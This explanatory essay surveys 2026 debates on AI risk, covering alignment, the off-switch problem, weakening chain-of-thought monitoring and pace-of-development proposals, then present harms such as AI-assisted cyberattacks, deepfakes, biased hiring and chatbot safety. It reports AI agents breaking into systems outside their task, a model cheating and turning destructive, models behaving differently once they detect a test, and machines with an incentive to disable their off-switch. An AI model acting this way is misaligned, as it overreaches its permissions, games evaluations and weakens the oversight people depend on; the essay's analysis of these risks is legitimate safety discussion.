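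Fortune (2026), citing OpenAI's own figures, reports that the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached a record in mid-August, and that several teams had stopped holding office hours for technical problems because agents now handle much of that work. But people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed. People also continued to set research priorities and decide which systems to deploy. The first premise is therefore partly a prediction, and the argument would be much less urgent if agents kept needing human help with tasks of this length.

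### An intellect grown by training

Pachocki and Russell use "alien" differently. Russell's aliens are visitors, and the important points are that they are superior and have given notice of their arrival. Pachocki means an intellect that people create on Earth, through a process quite unlike the one that produced their own.

Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed". In training, a program measures how well a model has done, slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its performance, and repeats this step using an enormous amount of computing power. Nobody writes the rules that the finished model follows. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside it, much as neuroscientists can in a brain, but they cannot fully describe how the whole system works. Pachocki concludes that people cannot assume such a system holds human principles or applies them to new situations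 as a person would.

The Huxiu commentary objects that the word "grown" shifts responsibility away from the builders, who control the training. This seems right about responsibility, but controlling the training does not settle what the model learns. A teacher who writes an exam controls every question, yet some pupils will learn the subject and others will learn how to pass, and both groups may get the same marks.

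Pachocki divides the problem into two parts. *Goal alignment* is whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal it is given, which includes following instructions in the right order of authority and working out what people mean by them. *Value alignment* is whether it holds general principles and acts reasonably on them when its orders are unclear or conflict, or when someone is trying to manipulate it. For example, a robot with good goal alignment brings coffee when asked, and if it also has good value alignment, it does not push a child aside on the way, even without being told not to.

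Pachocki admits that the boundary is blurry, because anyone who really cares about a request has to consider the values behind it. He considers value alignment more important in the long run. HAL illustrates why, because it tried hard to carry out its orders but had no decent way to handle a conflict between them.

Developers have two main methods of teaching values, and Pachocki finds a weakness in each:

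- **Rewarding good behaviour.** While a model practises tasks, another AI usually judges its actions against a written set of principles, and training reinforces the actions that comply. This works well on average but can fail in situations that the training did not cover. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents kept to a rule against manipulating people and still broke into systems that were outside their task.
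- **Building on human writing.** A model first learns from a vast body of text, which contains many kinds of character. Developers can add suitable texts or steer the model towards the better characters. But heavy training on very hard objectives can then teach it to reason in a motivated way, bending principles that sound good until they permit whatever achieves the goal.

Amodei gives an example of values generalising in a strange way. In an experiment with real training environments, Anthropic told its model Claude not to cheat but left it opportunities to do so. Claude cheated, and then began to behave destructively in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a "bad person". Anthropic solved the problem by instead inviting Claude to cheat, explaining that this would help the company understand its environments. Claude could then cheat without going on to act like a bad person in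 other ways.

Critics complain that experiments like these entrap a model by putting it in a situation where bad behaviour is the logical response. Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain similar traps, which developers will recognise only afterwards. That is a good reason to run the experiments, but it doesn't show how common such traps are.

Neither man thinks the task is hopeless. Pachocki, the chief scientist of one leading laboratory, says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Amodei, the chief executive of another, finds that training a model's general character carries over to new situations surprisingly well. Both still agree with the second premise, which is compatible with such progress because it is only that developers cannot yet rely on the result.

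### The robot that fetches coffee

An unreliable goal would matter less if the machine always let people correct it. In Russell's best-known example of why it might not, someone tells a robot to fetch coffee, and the robot has no other aim. As Russell puts it, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead," so the robot has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the robot has a 98% chance of bringing the coffee if it stays on, and that there is a 5% chance someone will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its chance of success is 0.95 × 0.98, or about 93%. If it disables the switch, no one can turn it off, but the time this takes lowers its chance from 98% to 97%. Because 97% is still higher than 93%, a robot whose only goal is to bring the coffee will disable the switch.

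In general, let *p* be the chance of success if the robot stays on, *q* the chance that someone switches it off, and *c* the cost of disabling the switch, measured as a loss in the chance of success. The robot does better by disabling the switch whenever

*q* × *p* > *c*.

By the same formula, the robot should leave the switch alone if shutdown is unlikely, or if tampering is difficult and likely to ruin the task. Its incentive to tamper grows when it has long assignments that people might interrupt, and when it has skills that make tampering easy.

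Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, made the general argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that, unless its designers took special precautions, a sufficiently advanced robot built only to play chess would resist shutdown, copy itself to other machines and acquire resources, since all of these would help it win more games. It would also protect its goal from changes, because a future self that no longer cared about chess would play less of it.

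Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which makes two claims. The "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. If so, Franzen cannot rely on intelligence alone to make a machine value human life. The "instrumental convergence thesis" holds that some intermediate aims are useful for many different final goals. Bostrom's examples include preserving oneself, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, and acquiring better technology and more resources.

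People share many of these aims, since money and good health help with most plans. They usually pursue them within limits, because they care about other things too and other people can stop them. A machine with a badly specified goal might not care about other things, and people might be unable to stop a very capable one.

Russell and three colleagues proposed a remedy in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2017). The robot in their model does not know exactly what the person wants. Let *U* be the value to the person of what the robot plans to do, which could be negative. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide whether to switch it off. If the person judges correctly, the expected values are:

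| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | E[*U*] |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Let the person decide | E[max(*U*, 0)] |

Letting the person decide can never be worth less than the robot's other two options, because the person allows good plans and stops bad ones. If the robot estimates a 60% chance that its plan is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10, acting at once is worth 2 on average and letting the person decide is worth 6, so the robot has a reason to keep its off switch working.

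The benefit disappears if the robot becomes certain that its plan is good, and it shrinks if the person often makes mistakes. The remedy also assumes that engineers can make a system care about what a person really wants while staying suitably unsure what that is. With a language model, they would have to produce that attitude through training, which runs into the difficulty described in the second premise.

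This reasoning applies to a machine that compares outcomes and picks the best. Arepo complains that such arguments are little help in predicting what actual AI will do, which is somewhat persuasive here, since a model may just have learned to stop when told. The third premise is easiest to defend as a claim about incentives. An agent that plans well towards a distant goal will come across these reasons, and someone has to make sure that other reasons outweigh them.

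### Noticing a problem in time

People routinely use faulty machines and fix the faults as they appear. The fourth premise is that this may not work with AI, because the usual ways of finding faults become less reliable as the systems improve.

OpenAI checks its models mainly by monitoring their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. Training rewards or penalizes only the result, so the model has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning. OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, mainly to avoid pressure to make the reasoning look respectable.

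Pachocki now reports that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. A model's reasoning increasingly mixes with messages to people, other AIs and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at managing their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. He believes researchers may overcome these problems, perhaps by combining the written reasoning with readings from inside the network. His admission carries particular weight because OpenAI has relied so heavily on the method.

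Testing before release has a similar weakness. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's alignment tests as tests. When researchers altered the internals of a test model so that it believed it was not being evaluated, its behaviour got worse. A good result may therefore show only how a model behaves during a test. The experiment is also mildly encouraging, because it shows that researchers can sometimes uncover problems hidden by good behaviour if they intervene in the model directly. Amodei compares this to opening a watch that still keeps time and finding a part that will soon break.

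Amodei doubts that we could rely on other AI systems to restrain a dangerous one, as several sceptics hope. He argues that many systems may be built on the same few models, so they could fail together. Attackers also have the advantage in some kinds of conflict, and a few bad systems could do great damage even among many good ones. His argument about shared faults is stronger than his argument about attackers, since LeCun makes a reasonable case for the defenders of computer networks.

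A developer that finds a fault in a model may still release it, because withholding a profitable model is expensive and the company may suspect that a less careful competitor will release one anyway. Sceptics who trust people to intervene at checkpoints need to address these commercial pressures as much as the technical problems.

### How certain the danger is

People can accept all four premises and still differ widely in how alarmed they are. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit in California, are the most alarmed. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's.

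Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution. Natural selection gave our ancestors a taste for sugar because it helped them survive and pass on their genes. Their descendants invented sweeteners that satisfy this taste but provide almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's wants to diverge from its training in the same way, once it can create options that its training never included. A superintelligence would pursue those odd wants with all the resources it could get, and people would die because they were in the way. Engineers normally learn from failures, but the first serious failure here would leave nobody to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on building superintelligence.

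In his January essay, Amodei rejects this degree of certainty. He warns against "doomerism", by which he means the belief that doom is inevitable and, more generally, quasi-religious thinking about AI risk. He says some prominent people in 2023 and 2024 used language that recalled religion or science fiction, and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thinks this made a backlash inevitable.

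He also criticises the reasoning of pessimists, who, he says, think that training an AI on many tasks will teach it that power helps with all of them, so it will inevitably seek power over people. He calls this a vague argument about incentives that its supporters mistake for "definitive proof". It assumes that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers find a jumble of humanlike motives and characters acquired from human writing.

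His own version of the danger is looser. Models develop many odd behaviours, and some will be persistent and some destructive. An AI might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, carry a moral idea to a murderous extreme, or conclude that it is playing a video game where the aim is to defeat everyone else. People can take the combination of intelligence, independence and poor control seriously without knowing which of these will happen.

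Yudkowsky's supporters complain that Amodei attacks a straw man and ignores the book that sets out the case. Yudkowsky replies that the number of goals is irrelevant. Writers use the example of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips because it is easy to explain. A machine with a hundred such goals would still have a use for every atom it could reach, and none of its goals would require living people. Another participant adds that Amodei is wrong to call single-minded behaviour a hidden assumption, because it is a conclusion of the pessimists' argument.

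The complaint is fair, but it does not refute Amodei. His evidence concerns present models, which do not appear to pursue any set of goals to the extreme, while Yudkowsky is describing a superintelligence that does. They disagree about whether the jumble of motives will persist as systems become more capable. Amodei himself observes that more capable models act more coherently over long tasks, which gives the pessimists some support, though nobody has yet observed systems at the far end of that trend.

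The philosopher Joe Carlsmith disputes a different step, Yudkowsky and Soares's inference that disaster is likely because AI systems will probably have alien motives. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that AIs with such motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. He accepts that strange motives would be dangerous in a machine that pursued long-term aims as far as it could, but sees no need to build one. Developers could aim for systems of intermediate ability that follow instructions, and use them to help make the next generation safe. This plan seems more promising than trying to perfect a machine's values on the first try, but it requires developers to know when a system has passed the intermediate stage, and to stay at that stage until the safety work is done.

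### The case for slowing down

In January, Amodei favoured laws requiring AI companies to disclose their safety practices, with stricter rules later if the evidence became stronger. In June, after the company's Mythos Preview model had shown how serious the cybersecurity risks were, he wrote that serious risks from AI acting on its own "may not be far behind". By September, he wanted the whole industry to slow down.

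In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for thinking that losing control of AI is already a practical concern. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second is the Hugging Face attack, in which he saw a swarm of agents pursue a goal together with fanatical devotion. The attack did little damage, but he thought a more capable swarm with similar faults could have caused a catastrophe. He added that milder incidents had occurred at other companies, including his own.

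He combines the two to forecast that a swarm could hijack the internet within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027). The forecast assumes that abilities keep improving at this pace, and he puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. He does not say that a swarm will do this, only that one might be able to. A hijacked internet would fall well short of human extinction, though people might find it extremely costly to regain control.

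Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause, because there was little useful work to do with the time. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so he thinks studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do show the relevant faults, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

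This is close to Ng's old objection that there was nothing productive to work on. Amodei answers that there now is, and he is probably right about the laboratory work. But inspectors, legal powers and international agreements also take years to arrange, and governments could have started on those in 2023 without a dangerous model to examine.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

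1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives an outside team, such as METR, the kind of continuing access that employees have. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and examines the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compares this to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
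2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some kinds of agreement would be legally difficult, so governments would have to help.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and that outsiders would confirm they had. It does not mean halting training. Trent (2026) reports in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed with Amodei within hours.

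Pachocki had taken a similar position a few days earlier. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

The Huxiu commentary finds two contradictions in Pachocki's essay. He admits that people do not understand these systems, yet he wants to build an automated AI researcher to help solve the problem. He also says that the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly is to defend against other AIs, while asking everyone to slow down. The commentary predicts that companies will keep training quickly and ignore the request to slow down.

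The first criticism is less damaging than it sounds because, as the commentary acknowledges, scientists have often used instruments they did not fully understand. People can also check some of an automated researcher's work even if they cannot explain its reasoning. The second criticism is harder to answer because any company can cite its competitors as a reason to continue, which is why both Pachocki and Amodei want rules that bind everyone.

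Others consider the proposals too weak. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a follow-up from the end of November, stresses that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. He still thinks a pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), replying for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would require many years of slower development, far more than the American lead over China allows. He wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then a determined attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, he would have developers resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.

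The disagreement depends largely on how long the safety research will take. If Amodei is right that a year or two would help greatly, the United States could perhaps manage the delay alone. But a national slowdown cannot provide enough time if the work takes a decade.

### The warnings of September 2026

Several researchers spoke out that month in more personal terms, including Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic and criticised both companies when he resigned. He said that Anthropic was racing to build superintelligence first because it believed it was the only responsible laboratory (Chivers, 2026, *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*). Coxon was leaving the industry and thought that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already" (Parekh, 2026, *AI: OpenAI’s ‘Alien Mind’ Essay, & Asimov’s Three Laws*).

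Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put his own estimate of the risk at more than 10% within ten years. Paul Christiano, who had written an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei and others, also supported the warning. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

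These are personal judgements. Coxon and Hubinger know from the inside how a leading laboratory works, and Christiano has studied the problem for many years, so their alarm deserves attention. But nobody can measure the probability of an event that has never happened, and experience of building AI does not make someone reliable at forecasting its effects on the world.

Carlsmith's earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), shows how much such a number depends on the estimates behind it. He divided the path to catastrophe into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had occurred. The steps were that capable planning agents become feasible by 2070, that people have strong incentives to build them, that safe ones prove much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones, that some seek power in damaging ways, that this permanently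 disempowers humanity, and that the result is an existential catastrophe. Multiplying them gave

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05,

or about 5%. Someone who thought safe agents twice as hard to get right, and raised only the 0.40 in the third place to 0.80, would arrive at 10%. Carlsmith himself later raised his overall estimate above 10%.

Among critics of the September warnings, Sharp considers anxiety about AI rational but called that month's conversation "absurd and irresponsible", while Trent treats the warnings as Anthropic's marketing, which is a poor explanation for a man leaving the industry. Amodei raises a different problem with bare percentages in his follow-up essay. He compares the common picture of AI risk to rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, and rejects it because people can change the odds. On that view, Hubinger's figure is a judgement about what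 developers and governments will probably do as well as about the machines.

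## The view that harms happening now should come first

The researchers who spoke out in September 2026 were mostly warning about events that had not happened, while people who put present harms first base their case on harms that have already occurred. Some of them think a takeover is a fantasy, but a person could expect one in 20 years and still want to help today's victims first.

The case depends partly on how strong the evidence is that AI causes these harms. That evidence is nearly conclusive for sexual deepfakes but rather thin for lost jobs.

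### Cyberattacks by people using AI agents

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps organisations protect their networks, said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers use software that lets AI agents search a network for weaknesses and exploit them. Developers designed these tools for "red teaming", in which an organisation pays people to attack its own systems to find weaknesses. Attackers now combine them with cheap open models, or with access to other models bought from illegal resellers. Attackers reportedly used one of the tools, Artex, to compromise the European Commission in October.

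According to the NCSC, the agents exploit familiar weaknesses and give a typical attacker no new capability, but they work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn at once from their failures and cost little to run. They can now find in minutes an unprotected entry point that might have gone unnoticed for years. The agency thinks ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. Its chief technology officer for architecture, David Chismon, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. He and LeCun could both be right, since LeCun's more hopeful forecast was about the long run.

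Officials had been less definite three weeks earlier. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that on 3 November experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more weaknesses, although software companies were finding and fixing far more of them. The Linux kernel project alone had patched over a thousand in a month. The agency may have needed those weeks to recognise a pattern that began in September. In Martin's account, its later announcement included no count of attacks, so the size of the rise is hard to judge.

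Japan does publish counts of data breaches. The Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) (roughly, "Recent trends in leaks of personal data through unauthorised access") lists the breaches that companies reported to the regulator each month. The number rose from 166 in April to 303 in September, then to 830 in the first 16 days of October, an increase from about 10 a day in September to about 52. The breaches since April had exposed roughly 260 million personal records, more than twice Japan's population, because many people's data leaked more than once.

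These figures may include duplicates, because when one company handles data for another, both may report the same event. A single attack on a large cloud provider could therefore produce a great many reports. The commission's document also does not mention AI, and Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says only that many of the breaches are thought to involve it. The British evidence shows that AI agents are taking part in attacks on organisations in several sectors. The Japanese evidence shows a steep rise in breaches from all causes, but nobody has yet shown how much of that rise AI explains.

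### Sexual deepfakes

A sexual deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording that shows a real person naked or in a sexual act. "Nudification" apps make such deepfakes from ordinary photographs. There is little doubt about AI's role, because the system itself produces the harmful material, although a person has to ask for it.

The best-known case began in late December 2025, when users of the social network X found that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, would undress people in photographs on request. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had posted and estimated that it had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group did not study the users' requests, so its total includes an unknown number of images of adults who had consented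 or did not exist. Even if only a small fraction of the images showed real people who had not consented, there would be a large number of victims.

The European Union has since changed its law. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced a prohibition that took effect on 2 December 2026. The ban, as Jarovsky (2026) quotes it in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, forbids anyone to sell, put into service or use an AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without explicit consent. It also covers material showing child sexual abuse. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

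The ban covers general-purpose systems as well as apps built for nudification. According to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026), providers must include adequate technical safeguards, such as abuse detection, before they place a system on the European market. It is too early to know how well this will work. People can run open models on their own computers, where no provider monitors them, so the ban will probably limit easy access more than it stops determined users.

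### Automated decisions about jobs

Employers use AI to screen job applications, and a biased system could treat thousands of applicants unfairly before anyone noticed. In the lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, says he was turned down for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let him pursue his age discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned.

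Workday denies that its software discriminates, and the judge's order did not decide whether it does. Many rejections alone do not prove discrimination, since most applications for most jobs fail. Outsiders usually cannot see how a screening system ranked people or what the employer did with the ranking, which is one reason such cases are hard to prove.

An experiment at the University of Washington gives firmer evidence about causation. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations, some with AI recommendations. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves so they could control the bias. People working alone, or with unbiased recommendations, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, people favoured the same race in up to 90% of cases.

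No real job was at stake, and an experienced recruiter might have been more sceptical. The result is still a problem for companies and regulators that rely on a human reviewer to catch a machine's mistakes. It is also a small, everyday example of passive loss of control, in which people formally make the decisions but mostly accept what the system proposes.

### Chatbots and vulnerable users

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that the chatbot had encouraged his dependence on it and discussed suicide methods with him, and that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without anyone stepping in. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that he had had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help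 more than 100 times.

Two months after the lawsuit, OpenAI published an estimate of how many of its users might be in danger. In a given week, about 0.15% of them had conversations that included explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With some 800 million weekly users at the time,

0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000,

or about 1.2 million people a week.

This shows that very many people in distress talk to a chatbot, but not that the chatbot made them worse. Any service with 800 million users will include people who are thinking about suicide, and the conversation may have helped some of them. To measure the effect, researchers would need to know what would have happened to similar people without the chatbot. In a single case like Raine's, the conversation record is detailed evidence of what the system did, and a court can judge whether a safer design would have responded differently.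 OpenAI added parental controls in September 2025, so at least some precautions required no scientific breakthrough.

### Lost work

Many economists expected AI to replace call centre workers first. The workforce data company Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that call centre employment had fallen 5.3% from its December 2023 peak. The fall began in rich countries. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who left found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, generally at lower pay.

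Figures from the Philippines, one of the world's largest suppliers of call centre work, seem to conflict with Revelio's. The country's industry association says its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026). The association has an interest in making the industry look healthy. Its figure also includes outsourcing firms other than call centres and covers only 2025, whereas Revelio measures the fall from December 2023, so the two figures could both be accurate.

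Employers may also have moved jobs from rich countries to the Philippines. That would explain growth there and losses elsewhere, but not the fall in the worldwide total. Chatbots are a plausible cause of that fall because it followed their arrival. But companies also cut jobs when interest rates rise or customers move to websites and apps, and Revelio's figures do not separate these causes. AI's responsibility is less certain for this harm than for the other four, though this one could easily become the largest.

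### The argument for priority

Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender have argued longer and more forcefully than almost anyone that present harms should come first. Gebru, a computer scientist, founded the Distributed AI Research Institute after leaving Google, and Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. When the Future of Life Institute called for its six-month pause in 2023, they and two colleagues published a reply arguing that the harms of AI come from the actions of people and companies that deploy automated systems, and that talk of powerful digital minds hides this. They wanted laws requiring companies to document their training data and disclose when text or images were machine-made.

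Later that year Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna developed the argument in *AI Causes Real Harm*, an article in Scientific American. Their examples included wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group in New York, focuses more on corporate power. Its 2025 report *Artificial Power* argues that the promise of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with human-level ability across most kinds of work, helps companies put off questions about the power they are gathering now.

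Three reasons for putting present harms first recur in this work. Present harms are certain, whereas a takeover may never happen. Their victims can describe what happened and ask for redress. People already know how to reduce many of these harms, through security updates, audits, bans and lawsuits, while nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe.

The five cases support these reasons unevenly. Deepfakes and data breaches certainly have real victims, but an applicant rejected by a biased system may never learn of the bias. It is also less clear how to remedy a shrinking occupation than how to fix an unpatched network. But the weakest case still concerns workers who have already lost their jobs, whereas no AI takeover has happened.

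AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group with offices in Berlin and Zurich, has published the most careful philosophical version of the argument. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that the group takes long-term risks seriously, but they object to the outsized attention that superintelligence receives while capable models already need governing. They direct much of their criticism at longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future should dominate our decisions.

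Their first objection is that many people talk about AGI as if its arrival were inevitable. Sam Altman, for example, has said that OpenAI knows how to build it. Once people accept that AGI is coming, they debate how to align it and stop asking whether anyone should build it, who should control it and under what limits. This is a good criticism of companies that present their own plans as inevitable, but it does not apply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who want governments to ban AGI altogether.

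The second objection concerns arithmetic. Suppose, to use an invented number, that a trillion people could live in the future if humanity survives, and that some action would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Its expected benefit is

0.01 × 1,000,000,000,000 = 10,000,000,000 lives,

which is more than everyone alive today. On this method, no harm that falls only on present people could ever come first. Loi and colleagues reply that the calculation gives a false impression of precision. The probability of a coin landing heads comes from repeated trials, but the probability of an AI catastrophe comes from asking experts for their opinions about something unprecedented.

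They are right about where the number comes from. But the objection, like the comparison with Pascal's wager, has little force against Hubinger, because his estimate would be alarming just for the sake of people now alive, many of them children. Although the estimate supports urgent action, it is still a guess, and his critics are entitled to ask what it is based on.

Loi and colleagues also doubt that the calculation is morally neutral. Adding up lives favours one approach to ethics over others, even when the aim is to prevent extinction, which almost everyone agrees would be bad. Someone who thinks in terms of rights may hold that a government must not let a biased system deny a person a job or a benefit, whatever gains it expects elsewhere. Dignity and justice are hard to include in such a sum, and in practice people tend to leave them out.

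People who worry mainly about the future may have reason to care about present harms, because some work on those harms could also address existential risk. Human rights violations can weaken democracy, weak democracies find it harder to cooperate, and countries that cannot cooperate may fail to deal with a threat to everyone. Loi and colleagues consider this route to catastrophe about as plausible as a misaligned AI, and say that longtermists neglect it because it is harder to model. They admit that showing how common this bias is would require empirical research.

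AlgorithmWatch develops methods for assessing how AI systems will affect fundamental rights, investigates discrimination and the effects of data centres, and tests chatbots before elections. In its work on German regional and Swiss national elections, it found that safeguards against election misinformation often failed to recognise regional candidates. Companies and regulators can act on such findings without settling any question about superintelligence.

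Loi and colleagues write that work on accountability today and research on long-term safety could in principle inform each other. They believe this becomes impossible when people treat extinction as a different order of problem, because "one framework is designed to override the other". Their claim is about how longtermists reason, and researchers can separately check whether concern about extinction has actually taken attention and resources away from present harms.

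### Do extinction warnings distract the public?

*Big bang, low bar* recounts that in June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Many critics said similar things that year, but few offered evidence. Two political scientists at the University of Zurich then tested the idea.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, each of whom took part in only one. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

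Each experiment divided people into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the result. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

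If extinction stories distract people, reading them should reduce concern about immediate harms. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines in points on each scale. Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, so some results could look meaningful by chance. The last column gives *p*-values adjusted for this. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted *p* |
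|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
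| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing existential harm. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they slightly increased it. The only result suggesting distraction was a drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The third experiment, which was larger, did not reproduce it.

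In the third experiment, participants in every group also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely. They rated the impact of the two as roughly equal. Extinction would presumably have a greater impact than biased software, so this result suggests that the question about impact did not measure quite what the researchers intended. The near-significant drop came from the same question, which is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from it in either direction.

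Some readers have treated the study as settling the question. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes from it that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more cautious, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

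Her caution is right, because the experiments measured what people believed after reading five headlines, and years of news coverage might have a different effect. Participants could also give every harm a high score, whereas legislators with limited time and foundations with fixed budgets have to choose which harms to address. Critics such as Gebru were mainly worried about people in those positions, and the study provides little evidence about them.

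Campaigners have found that extinction is not a very effective message. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children mobilised them most, and messages about existential risk least. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, and find it hard to picture exponential growth or to see how extinction relates to their own lives. They aimed to help campaigners gain public support, not to measure what people worry about. But if warnings of extinction barely move the public, they are unlikely to be crowding out public concern about jobs.

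### Lawmakers' time and funders' money

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the institutional side of the claim as an argument that talk of existential risk increases AI hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer those debates towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. Together these effects are supposed to distract from the harm AI does now.

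They find little support for any of the four. ChatGPT probably caused both the boom in investment and the rise in concern, so the two would have grown together even if neither caused the other. Executives had political power long before anyone asked them about extinction. Companies also react quickly to present problems that embarrass them, as Google did in 2024 when it withdrew an image generator that made inaccurate pictures of historical people.

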